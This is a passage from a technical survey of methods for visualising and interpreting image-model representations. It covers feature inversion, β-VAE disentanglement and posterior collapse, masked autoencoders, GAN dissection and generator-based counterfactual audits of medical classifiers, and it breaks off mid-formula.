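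These classifiers compute their answers from the pooled vector, so any image with the same pooled vector would get the same category, and a perfect decoder would score close to 100% in both columns. The low scores in the table therefore mean that this decoder failed to use information that the pooled vector contains. This differs slightly from the conclusion of Neukirch and colleagues that images from pooled vectors are unreliable for studying a network's structure. Guidance may have contributed to the low scores, because the pooled version needed a strength of 8 towards a general text prompt for a high-quality image, compared with 1.75 for the grid.

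Images decoded from ResNet-50's grid, unlike the noise-like metamers of standard networks, contain objects that other networks also recognise. The original category was among the top five predictions 85% of the time for ConvNeXt and 87% for SwinV2, about the same as for ResNet-50 itself (87%).

The method can also show where a change in the representation affects the image. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's representation of indigo buntings into three components and reduced each in turn to a quarter of its strength. They decoded the original and reduced versions from the same starting noise and took the median difference over five such pairs. Without the shared noise, ordinary variation between samples would hide the effect. One component mainly affected the sky, another the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches. Amplifying a component worked less well, possibly because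 it produced vectors larger than any in the decoder's training data.

### Estimating the uncertainty before sampling

These techniques also show how much private content a shared representation can reveal. Perera and colleagues recovered detailed images even after a privacy defence had altered the representations. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), Meehan, Bordes and colleagues reconstructed a black swan from a patch of water in a training photograph.

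The method of Perera and colleagues, from November 2026, estimates what is uncertain before it generates anything. One network predicts the average $\mu(z)$ of the images compatible with $z$, in the compressed space of an autoencoder. Another predicts a matrix $A(z)$ that describes how those images spread around the average. Together they give a random starting point

$$s = \mu(z) + A(z)\,\varepsilon$$

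where $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise. A flow-matching network, which also receives $z$, then moves $s$ towards a realistic image.

The matrix also describes how neighbouring values vary together. For example, if a representation doesn't determine exactly where an edge runs, moving the edge changes several nearby values at once. Two values with a correlation of 0.9 cover only $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ times the area of two independent values with the same spread. Treating neighbouring values as independent would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of possible images. To keep the matrix manageable, Perera and colleagues allow direct links only within a window of 5 by 5 positions.

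From $A$ they compute an uncertainty map, which gives the standard deviation at each position:

$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j A_{kj}^2}$$

A viewer could use such a map to find the parts of an image that the representation leaves open without comparing dozens of samples. But the map includes the network's own errors. If $m$ is the true average of the compatible images and $\mu$ the predicted one, the spread that the second network learns is

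$$\mathrm{Cov}(x\,|\,z) + (m-\mu)(m-\mu)^\top .$$

A poor prediction of the average therefore looks like missing information. Conversely, a detail that the decoder can predict from its surroundings gets a low uncertainty even if the encoder ignored it. Perera and colleagues use the uncertainty map to improve the images, but their measurements don't test whether its values are correct.

The predicted spread improves the images only slightly. LPIPS measures how different two images are by comparing their activations in an image network, so lower is better. For ConvNeXt, LPIPS was 0.197 when starting from ordinary noise, 0.175 when starting from the average plus the same amount of noise everywhere, and 0.171 with the full method, which uses the predicted spread. With perfect training, all three would produce the same distribution of images, because the starting point only makes that distribution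 easier to reach.

Perera and colleagues also retrained earlier methods on the same data and compared them. FIA-Align and FIA-Flow come from a 2026 paper by Ren and others, and FIA-Flow returns a single image per representation. These are the results for two of the encoders, with the DINOv3 value first and the SigLIP 2 value second:

| Method | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Distance after encoding again |
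|---|---|---|---|
| FIA-Flow, one step | 21.35 / 21.01 | 0.218 / 0.213 | 0.051 / 0.282 |
| FIA-Align | 21.26 / 20.84 | 0.461 / 0.431 | 0.148 / 0.424 |
| Perera and colleagues | 20.57 / 20.20 | 0.193 / 0.197 | 0.041 / 0.282 |
| FeatInv | 15.75 / 14.50 | 0.375 / 0.391 | 0.063 / 0.350 |

For both encoders, FIA-Align ranks second in pixel accuracy but last in perceptual similarity. FeatInv ranks last in pixel accuracy, with roughly 3.5 times FIA-Align's squared error for DINOv3, yet its images are perceptually closer to the originals than FIA-Align's. PSNR penalises plausible detail that differs from the original, while LPIPS penalises differences in fine texture less. Both metrics compare each sample with one original, so neither can show whether a set of samples varies as much as it should.

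The last column is more relevant for interpretation because it measures whether an image has the representation it is supposed to illustrate. FIA-Align is clearly the worst of the four on this measure too. A decoder can thus come close to the original pixels by blurring uncertain details and still return an image that the encoder represents quite differently.

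## Models trained with a decoder of their own

In an autoencoder, the decoder is part of the model being studied, so when changing the representation changes the picture, it changes the model's own output. When researchers instead add a decoder to a frozen encoder, a fault in the pictures can come from either network.

The drawback is that only that one decoder has to be able to use the representation. Suppose an autoencoder stores the horizontal and vertical positions of a disc in two coordinates. Another could store their sum and difference and draw the same pictures, because its decoder would learn to convert them back. *Disentangling Action Sequences* (2020) points out that a suitable decoder always exists, so the coordinates need not follow a structure that people would recognise.

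### The objective of a variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder of Kingma and Welling restricts this freedom a little, because its decoder receives noisy coordinates $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the encoder's mean and spread and $\varepsilon_i$ is standard random noise. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

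Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's bell curve for the image $x$, $p(x|z)$ is the probability the decoder gives the image, and $p(z)$ is the standard bell curve. The expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the complete model.

The first term is high when the decoder can recover the image from the noisy $z$. The second term charges for each coordinate that depends on the image. For one coordinate, the charge is

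$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

A coordinate's KL divergence from the standard normal prior is zero if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, but the coordinate is then pure noise. A useful coordinate needs a small spread and a mean that differs between images. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and the means vary around zero with a variance of 0.99, the average KL divergence is about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits.

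Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe the coordinates of $z$ as noisy channels and the average KL divergence from the prior as an upper limit on the information they transmit. A low average therefore proves that little information reaches the decoder, whereas a bad reconstruction alone does not. The limit applies to the noisy $z$, not to the mean $\mu$, which researchers usually take as the representation.

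The noise also makes the decoder confuse images whose representations lie close together. This confusion causes the least error when the images look alike, so training tends to give similar images nearby representations.

The β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, applied to simple shapes, multiplies the second term by a number $\beta$:

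$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With $\beta$ above 1, training penalizes information in the representation more heavily. Researchers hope that each coordinate will then represent one property of the image, such as size or position. They call such a representation "disentangled" and the properties "factors".

### A latent traversal, step by step

Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 10 coordinates and $\beta = 4$ on 737,280 small pictures. Each shows a heart, an oval or a square at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in one of 6 sizes and at one of 40 angles. For a traversal, they encoded a picture, held nine coordinates at the resulting values, varied the remaining one over a range of three standard deviations around zero, and decoded an image at each step.

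Varying the fourth coordinate changed the shape's size. Two others moved the shape horizontally and vertically, and two more rotated it, corresponding roughly to the sine and cosine of its angle. The remaining five had no effect. The coordinates separated these properties well but, as Higgins and colleagues note, not perfectly.

In the autoencoder that stores sums and differences, the same procedure would move the shape diagonally, so one coordinate would change two factors at once. A viewer who saw only this smooth movement might mistake it for a single factor. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) gives a real example from images that vary in rotation and lighting. It compares 130 β-VAEs and shows traversals for those that scored best on a label-free measure of disentanglement. In these models, every coordinate changed both rotation and lighting.

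Traversals can also pass through representations that no real image has. Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary variational autoencoder on pictures of a single blurred dot. The model spread the dot's horizontal and vertical position over four coordinates, and in places a tiny step in the representation made the dot jump. Near these jumps, the decoder sometimes drew two dots. A β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used only two coordinates, and the dot moved smoothly.

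A traversal tests the decoder, usually from one starting image. Higgins and colleagues therefore also plotted how the encoder's output changed with position, size and angle, averaged over the other factors. The rotation coordinates repeated after a full turn for the heart, half a turn for the oval and a quarter turn for the square, matching each shape's symmetry.

Even a clean traversal depends on the training data. In another experiment, Higgins and colleagues used an amoeba-like figure with four arms whose lengths always changed in linked pairs. The model learned one coordinate for each pair rather than one for each arm, plus one that acted as a switch. Someone who saw only the traversals could not tell whether the arms can grow separately, because the lengths in each pair were correlated throughout the training data, as in the three-number example.

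Burgess and colleagues suggest why a β-VAE often separates factors. Some factors reduce the reconstruction error more than others, so encoding them more precisely is useful. The encoder can only set precision separately for each coordinate, so it helps to give each factor its own coordinate. To test part of this explanation, they gave a model the true factors of the shape pictures and slowly raised the amount of information it could transmit. The model transmitted only position up to about 5 nats, added size at about 6 nats, and added shape and rotation later. The explanation works less well for the two position factors, because they always received equal amounts of information and so no difference in precision could separate them.

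Separating factors in this way often makes reconstructions worse. Higgins and colleagues found that disentangled models tended to produce blurry reconstructions, while the sharpest often came from entangled models. A researcher who picked the model with the sharpest reconstructions would therefore often pick one whose coordinates are hard to interpret.

### Why unlabelled images cannot identify the factors

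Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone can't determine which coordinates are the right ones. A simple case shows why. Let two factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard bell curves, and define

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

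The new coordinates are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. A decoder that first converts them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$ produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities. An unlabelled dataset of any size therefore cannot show whether the true factors are $z_1$ and $z_2$ or $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$.

The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

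$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Changing any one of the original factors changes all the new coordinates. A method given only images can't distinguish the original factors from the new coordinates, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice. A method can succeed if its bias toward certain solutions happens to fit the real factors. Burgess and colleagues describe one bias that might fit, which is toward giving factors different precision.

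Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well existing preferences work. They combined six methods, including the β-VAE, with seven datasets and six strengths of the added penalty, and trained each combination from 50 random starts. They then scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, which require knowing the true factors.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start, so a lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

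The researchers found no reliable way to pick the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar quantities showed no clear relation to the scores. They also took settings that had scored well in one case and compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones. The chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than a random choice, when the measure was also different.

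Given these results, a single published traversal is weak evidence about a method. Training from another random start might have produced coordinates that each mix several factors, and when someone picks the clearest traversal by eye, their judgment substitutes for the missing labels. The traversal can still be accurate for the model it shows.

The study is limited by its simple datasets and by penalty strengths that the researchers fixed in advance, since other values might have favoured particular methods. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another. Locatello and colleagues recommend using additional information, for example that certain images share a factor or that frames of a video follow one another.

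### Good pictures from an unused representation

A variational autoencoder can also learn to produce convincing images while its representation contains almost nothing. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, demonstrated it with handwritten digits and a powerful decoder that draws each pixel with the help of those already drawn. They reported the two terms of the objective separately. The rate is the charge for information, and the distortion is the negative of the first term, so low values of both are better. The same model gave these results at four values of $\beta$:

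| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Sum | Reconstructions | Newly generated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Almost exact | Very poor |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Same digit and style | Poor |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit, details vary | Very good |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input | Good |

In the last row, the model received an 8 and drew a well-formed 3. Its rate proves that the decoder got almost no information about the input. But the sum of rate and distortion, which an ordinary variational autoencoder minimises, is almost the same as in the row above, where the model usually preserved the digit and the width of its strokes. We therefore can't tell from that sum, or from the quality of new images, whether a model uses its representation.

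Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) show in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that collapse can happen even when training works perfectly. Many researchers had blamed it on difficulties early in training. The encoder's bell curve usually only approximates the ideal distribution over representations, and using $z$ adds a penalty to the loss for the mismatch. If the decoder can predict the images equally well without $z$, the loss is lower when it ignores $z$.

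Similarly, whatever the decoder can predict from neighbouring pixels tends to stay out of an image's representation. Chen and colleagues use this deliberately by restricting the decoder to a small window of earlier pixels, so that it can model texture by itself but needs $z$ for the overall shape. When such a model generates realistic fur, the decoder has therefore filled in most of the detail, even though it was trained together with the encoder.

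*Latent Variable Modelling Using Variational Autoencoders* (2022) describes a simple check, which is to give the decoder representations of different images and see whether its output changes. Alemi and colleagues prevent collapse by setting $\beta$ below 1. This conflicts with disentanglement, which usually calls for a $\beta$ above 1.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) derives a threshold for collapse in models with bell-shaped distributions. Collapse occurs when the noise variance that the decoder assumes in the images exceeds the variance of the data in its most variable direction. The decoder then treats all differences between images as noise. *λ-VAE* (2026) gives another explanation of collapse and a new remedy.

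### Completing a masked picture

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a masked autoencoder on incomplete pictures. They divide each picture into patches and hide a random 75% of them. The encoder processes only the visible patches (49 of 196, for example), and a small decoder then predicts the pixels of the hidden ones.

The hidden part of the completed picture is filled-in detail, because the encoder never received it. If the decoder draws a dog's missing ear correctly, the visible patches must have contained enough clues, and some of them must have reached the decoder. But the picture doesn't show which network inferred the ear. The encoder may have recognised a dog, or it may have passed on the fur and the outline of the head, from which the decoder inferred the rest.

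Errors are just as ambiguous. If a ball lies entirely behind the mask, its absence from the completed picture says nothing about the encoder.

*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) finds that reconstruction error falls when either the encoder or the decoder gets larger, so better completions need not come from a better encoder. It also compares masked autoencoders with different patch sizes and proportions of hidden patches. Their reconstruction error did not predict how well the encoders recognised objects, either with a linear probe or after fine-tuning on labels.

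### Pixel error and recognition

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) explains why a model can reconstruct pictures well but be poor at recognising what they show. If a decoder makes a whole picture of 10,000 pixels 5 brightness levels too dark, the total squared error is 250,000. If it instead gets the edge of an animal's ear wrong by 60 levels in 50 pixels, the error is only 180,000. Training on pixel error therefore gives more weight to the slight change in brightness, although the ear may matter more for recognising the animal.

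To measure this, Balestriero and LeCun split photographs into principal components. The first components, which account for most of the variation in the pixels, mostly describe broad areas of light and colour, and later ones describe finer structure. For TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, they kept either the first or the last components and trained a new classifier on the filtered images:

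| Components kept | Share of pixel variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 45% |
| Last | 20% | 55% |

The images with much less of the pixel variance were easier to classify. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap slightly.) The first components are still useful, since guessing among TinyImagenet's 200 categories would be right only 0.5% of the time. But an autoencoder learns them first and learns the later, more useful components much more slowly, so the pictures can look good long before the encoder has learned the features needed for recognition.

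The filtering experiment concerns the images, not an autoencoder's representation. To study the representation, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from 10 ImageNet categories. One of each pair learned only to reconstruct the photographs, while the other also learned to classify them from the same representation. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The gap remained when they replaced the linear probe with a more flexible one.

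The weaker encoder may still have represented the category, but in a form that was harder for the probes to extract. Reconstruction error does not measure how accessible a property is. If a person can recognise the dog in the encoder's reconstruction, the information must be in the representation or in what the decoder adds to it.

The conflict also depends on the data. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and recognition need mostly the same components, and a representation with a fifth as many numbers as the image can serve both. Cluttered backgrounds, higher resolution and finer categories increase the conflict.

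Masking can make representations learned by reconstruction more useful for recognition. Balestriero and LeCun calculate that for linear models, hiding patches can move the representation towards the components that help recognition, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the pixels does not. The best patch size varies with the dataset, and masking mostly does harm when the images already lack a background. The largest model of He and colleagues, trained with masking and then further trained on labels, reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Learning by reconstruction can thus lead to excellent recognition, but we can't tell from the reconstructions how good the recognition will be.

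*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) provides newer evidence for the same conclusion. Autoencoders trained without masks, using either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, kept improving their reconstructions of new images after their recognition accuracy had peaked. The paper therefore warns against choosing a model by its reconstruction error.

*JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) tests eight types of mask on an encoder that predicts representations instead of pixels. It ranks the masks by how much of the hidden content a prior can't recover. With the four lowest-ranked types, a linear probe recognised 43.1% of images, compared with 62.4% for the other four. Across all eight, recognition generally improved as the amount of pixel content a probe could recover fell. Strip masks were an exception. They made the encoder lose pixel detail without improving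 recognition, so discarding detail is evidently not enough by itself.

### Generators without an encoder

Generative adversarial networks have no encoder, but their layers hold representations that researchers can inspect and change. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators of indoor scenes and churches. The later layers compute the image entirely from a middle layer, so that middle layer must contain the information about every visible object. The researchers wanted to know how that information is arranged.

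The layer has 512 units, each a small map of activity across the image. A separate network labelled the objects in the generated images, and Bau and colleagues measured how well each unit's active area overlapped with each kind of object. For example, one unit in a dining-room generator was active mainly where there were tables, whatever their colour, material or angle.

Overlap alone does not show that a unit causes the table to appear, so the researchers searched for the 20 units with the largest effect on a kind of object and set them to zero. In a generator of conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains and windows while leaving the rest of the scene. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared.

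Bau and colleagues suspect that tables and chairs are hard to remove from conference rooms because they define that kind of room. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. A simpler possibility is that the generator spreads these objects over more than 20 units. The successful removals are stronger evidence, because they show that the generator itself depends on the units that were turned off to draw the object.

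The effect of switching units on also depended on the surroundings. By switching on 20 units for doors, Bau and colleagues could add a door to a building, in a size and style that matched it, but not to the sky or a tree. The later layers must therefore combine the signal for a door with information about the rest of the scene.

The method can also repair visible defects in generated images. Bau and colleagues picked out 20 units that were active where these defects appeared. Switching them off improved the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

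Inspecting the images a generator produces cannot show what it never draws. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, therefore counted the pixels belonging to each of 336 kinds of object in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs. They summarised the difference as

$$\|\mu_g-\mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

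where $\mu$ contains the average pixel counts, $\Sigma$ describes how the counts vary together, and $g$ and $t$ stand for generated and training images. For bedrooms, three successive generators scored 428.4, 85.2 and 22.6. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so even the best generator's differences were well above sampling noise. It drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

To see what happens to a missing object, the researchers tried to make a generator reproduce photographs that contain it. Searching for the right random input failed because the network had too many layers, so they searched instead for a middle-layer representation that the later layers could turn into the photograph. Every image the generator makes passes through those later layers, so it can't produce anything that they can't.

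The search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly. Given photographs of churches with large human figures in front, it returned plausible churches but omitted the figures entirely rather than blurring or distorting them. The search could still have missed a way to reproduce the real photographs, though its success on generated images makes this less likely.

Researchers have found similar omissions in newer generators. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the fixed list of objects with 32,000 visual concepts learned from data and compares how strongly they appear in natural and generated images. All four generators it tests underrepresent some concepts and exaggerate others, and underrepresentation is more common.

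*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion struggles to draw beakers and black-and-white rainbows, though it can draw other things in black and white. It suggests that such images are too rare in the training data. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) finds that diffusion models succeed more than 80% of the time with a single object but have trouble with several. This result makes it more plausible that the decoder, not CLIP, caused some of the swapped colours in the unCLIP reconstructions of scenes with several objects.

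*FeatInv* builds on Stable Diffusion, so a beaker may be missing from its images because of a limitation in the generator rather than the encoder. A researcher could test this by checking whether the decoder ever reproduces a beaker from any encoder's representation.

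## Counterfactual images and audits of classifiers

Researchers use generated images in two similar kinds of experiment that answer different questions. In one, they edit a representation and look at the decoded picture, as in a latent traversal or the colour swap in SigLIP 2. In the other, they alter an image, run a classifier on it and record its output.

The first experiment compares $g(z)$ with $g(z+\delta)$, where $g$ is the decoder. It shows how the decoder responds to the edit $\delta$ and doesn't involve a classifier. The second experiment compares $C(x)$ with $C(x')$, where $C$ is the classifier, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the altered one. The classifier stays the same, so any difference between its outputs must come from the differences between the images. The second experiment therefore gives causal evidence about the classifier, but not about the world. For example, if drawing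 glasses on a face raises the predicted age, the classifier responds to something in that edit, but this isn't evidence that glasses affect a person's age.

The altered image must also be easy to interpret, so it should differ from the original in a few visible ways. An adversarial example changes the classifier's answer without any visible difference, while replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes too many things at once. Researchers therefore usually make counterfactual images with a generator.

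### How StylEx finds what changes an answer

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which looks for such changes one at a time. It uses StyleGAN2, an adversarial generator that sets the look of an image using a long list of numbers called style coordinates. A single coordinate often controls one visible property, such as whether a cat's mouth is open.

Ordinary training of a generator doesn't involve the classifier, so the generator may omit the very details on which the classifier relies. StylEx therefore brings the classifier into the training. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a vector. The generator receives this vector together with the classifier's output $C(x)$ and learns to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Besides the usual penalties for unrealistic or inaccurate images, training penalises

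$$D_{KL}\big(C(\hat{x})\,\|\,C(x)\big),$$

which is large when the classifier answers differently for the reconstruction than for the photograph.

A program then increases and decreases each style coordinate in many images, runs the classifier on the results and averages the change in the score for a chosen category. It discards coordinates that raise the score whether they are increased or decreased, and picks the one with the largest effect. It then sets aside the images in which this coordinate has a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

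Finally, people look at pairs of images that differ in one coordinate. For a classifier of perceived age, every participant used the word "glasses" to describe the top coordinate. In another test, participants saw examples of one coordinate's effect and picked which of two animations matched it. They were right 92% to 98% of the time across four classifiers, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test the effect on the classifiers, the researchers changed up to ten coordinates in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the answer flipped:

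| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic swelling of the retina | 0% | 100% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |

When trained without the classifier, the generator produced only healthy retinas, so no edit could show the disease. Including the classifier in training made little difference for faces. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing 94% of the classifier's answers required editing 40 coordinates.

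These results leave open whether the classifier responds to the visible change itself. Because the generator learns to reproduce the classifier's answers, it could add a faint pattern along with the visible change. The classifier might then respond to the pattern, while participants would still say "glasses". To rule this out, researchers would have to change the visible property without using the generator.

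### Three medical audits

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists viewed the image pairs and proposed reasons why each change affected the classifier.

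Some of the changes were signs that doctors already knew. Spoke-shaped clouding of the lens raised the prediction of cataract, wider retinal veins raised the prediction of smoking, and an enlarged heart raised the prediction of an abnormal X-ray. Other changes were unrelated to the disease itself. Thicker eyeliner raised the prediction of low haemoglobin. It was also associated with a higher prediction that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected a confounder. The exposure of an X-ray affected the prediction of abnormality, perhaps because hospitals often X-ray sicker patients with portable machines, whose images vary more.

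Unexpectedly, a thicker corneal arcus, a ring in the eye common in old age, lowered the prediction of poorly controlled blood sugar, even though blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel guessed that the screening programme that supplied the photographs had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were relatively healthy.

Lang and colleagues warn that they did not design the method to assess causal links between features and diseases. Paler eyelid margins raised the classifier's prediction of high blood sugar, but only a medical study could show whether diabetes makes eyelids paler.

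In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes, including two smartphone apps. They used one collection of ordinary photographs and one of close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, and trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and collection. From each photograph, a generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant.

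DeGrave and colleagues discarded photographs for which any classifier's pair failed or had visible defects, leaving 192 photographs and 960 pairs. Two dermatologists examined the pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. They first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs.

For every classifier, the most common difference between the benign and malignant versions of an image was darker pigment in the lesion. The darker pigment usually appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect, but for the classifier ModelDerm it appeared in the benign version of dermatoscope images, which were absent from its training data. In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was darker skin around the lesion, which consistently appeared in the malignant version. This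 difference appeared most often for a classifier trained only on light skin.

DeGrave and colleagues note that the percentages in such an audit depend partly on how many photographs contain a feature, what the generator tends to change and what dermatologists notice. The percentages therefore don't measure how strongly a classifier responds to the feature.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used a simpler generator for chest X-rays. They trained an autoencoder separately from the classifier and then moved its representation in the direction that most changes the classifier's output:

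$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial C(g(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = g(z_\lambda)$$

Varying $\lambda$ gives a short video in which the suspected sign of disease fades or grows. The decoder can produce only certain kinds of change, which helps to avoid the invisible changes seen in adversarial examples.

### Checks that do not use the generator

In DeGrave and colleagues' generated image pairs, a pinker background had pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". To check this directly, they shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images with a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign answers from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, which confirmed the finding from the generated pairs. The largest effect was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This test didn't use a generator, so a pattern hidden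 in generated images can't explain the result.

No formula can change most of the other features, such as irregular pigment networks, in isolation, so the evidence for them still depends on the generators. DeGrave and colleagues also could not separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting. A classifier's reliance on either would be a problem, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

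Agreement with medical knowledge, as with the enlarged heart, is weaker confirmation because it makes a finding plausible but doesn't test the classifier. Lang and colleagues present their explanations as hypotheses for later studies. Exposure would be well suited to a direct test because it is about as easy to change in a real X-ray as colour is in a photograph.

A radiologist suspected that the chest X-ray classifier detected pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Heatmaps made from the videos and by three older methods fit this suspicion, overlapping only 1% to 3% with the area that experts had outlined. But wrong outlines or another condition could also explain the low overlap, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the images may have been too small to show the edge of the lung. Removing only the tube from X-rays would be a better test.

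To check that their explanations depend on the classifier, Cohen and colleagues replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer. The heatmaps from their method changed faster than those from the older methods. They also found that passing an X-ray through the autoencoder, without any other change, lowered the predicted probability of disease by an average of 0.12 for patients who had the disease and 0.04 for those who didn't. The autoencoder must therefore lose or alter something the classifiers use, and the videos can't show features that the autoencoder can't reproduce.

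Another way to validate a method is to test it on a classifier with a known fault. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) combines classifiers of facial attributes so that one attribute affects the prediction of another. It then compares how several classifiers respond to the same counterfactual images, and the comparison reveals this link.

### What radiologists gained from the videos

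In Cohen and colleagues' reader study, two radiologists rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in 240 positive predictions, 40 for each of six findings. Half of the predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each case twice, once with the older heatmaps and once with the video and its heatmap.

The videos slightly raised the radiologists' confidence in the classifier's correct predictions, by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong predictions should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04, a change compatible with no effect. Overall, the videos did not help the radiologists catch the classifier's mistakes.

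*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short account of the same study, gives results for each finding. For suspected masses, the readers' confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. In some of the wrong cases, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the error obvious. The study had two readers and six findings, so a difference of this size for one finding is only suggestive.

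### When several things change at once

The main objection to counterfactual images is that a generator may change several correlated properties together. Suppose a classifier's score depends on two properties $a$ and $b$ with unknown weights, and an edit changes both:

$$\Delta s = w_a\,\Delta a + w_b\,\Delta b$$

If properties $a$ and $b$ both increase by 1 and the classifier's score rises by 0.4, the classifier may use only $a$, only $b$, or both. We can distinguish these cases with an image in which only $b$ changes, but not with more images that have the same joint change.

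DeGrave and colleagues traced one cause of unnecessary changes to how the generator was trained. In the earlier method they built on, the discriminator compared images meant to look malignant with real photographs that the classifier had labeled malignant. If rulers were more common in those photographs, the generator could learn to add rulers even if they did not affect the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues had the discriminator compare generated images with all real photographs instead, so training no longer rewarded adding rulers to images meant to look malignant. They also compared two generated versions with each other rather than with the original, so a flaw common to all the generator's images would appear in both.

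Changing an image as little as possible is not always the right aim. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that a classifier may use several correlated attributes. A method that edits only the main one would score well for making few changes but miss the classifier's reliance on the others.

Sometimes the properties can't vary separately at all. A circle already encloses the largest possible area for its perimeter, so no larger shape has the same perimeter. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Pathomics Feature Visualization via Correlation-aware Conditional Feature Editing*, deal with this problem in images of cell nuclei, which they describe by 75 measurements. A variational autoencoder learns which combinations of measurements occur. To give measurement $k$ the value $v$, a program searches for a point $u$ in the autoencoder's representation that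 minimises

$$\lambda_1\big(D(u)_k - v\big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\big(D(u)_j - y_j\big)^2 + \lambda_3\|u\|^2$$

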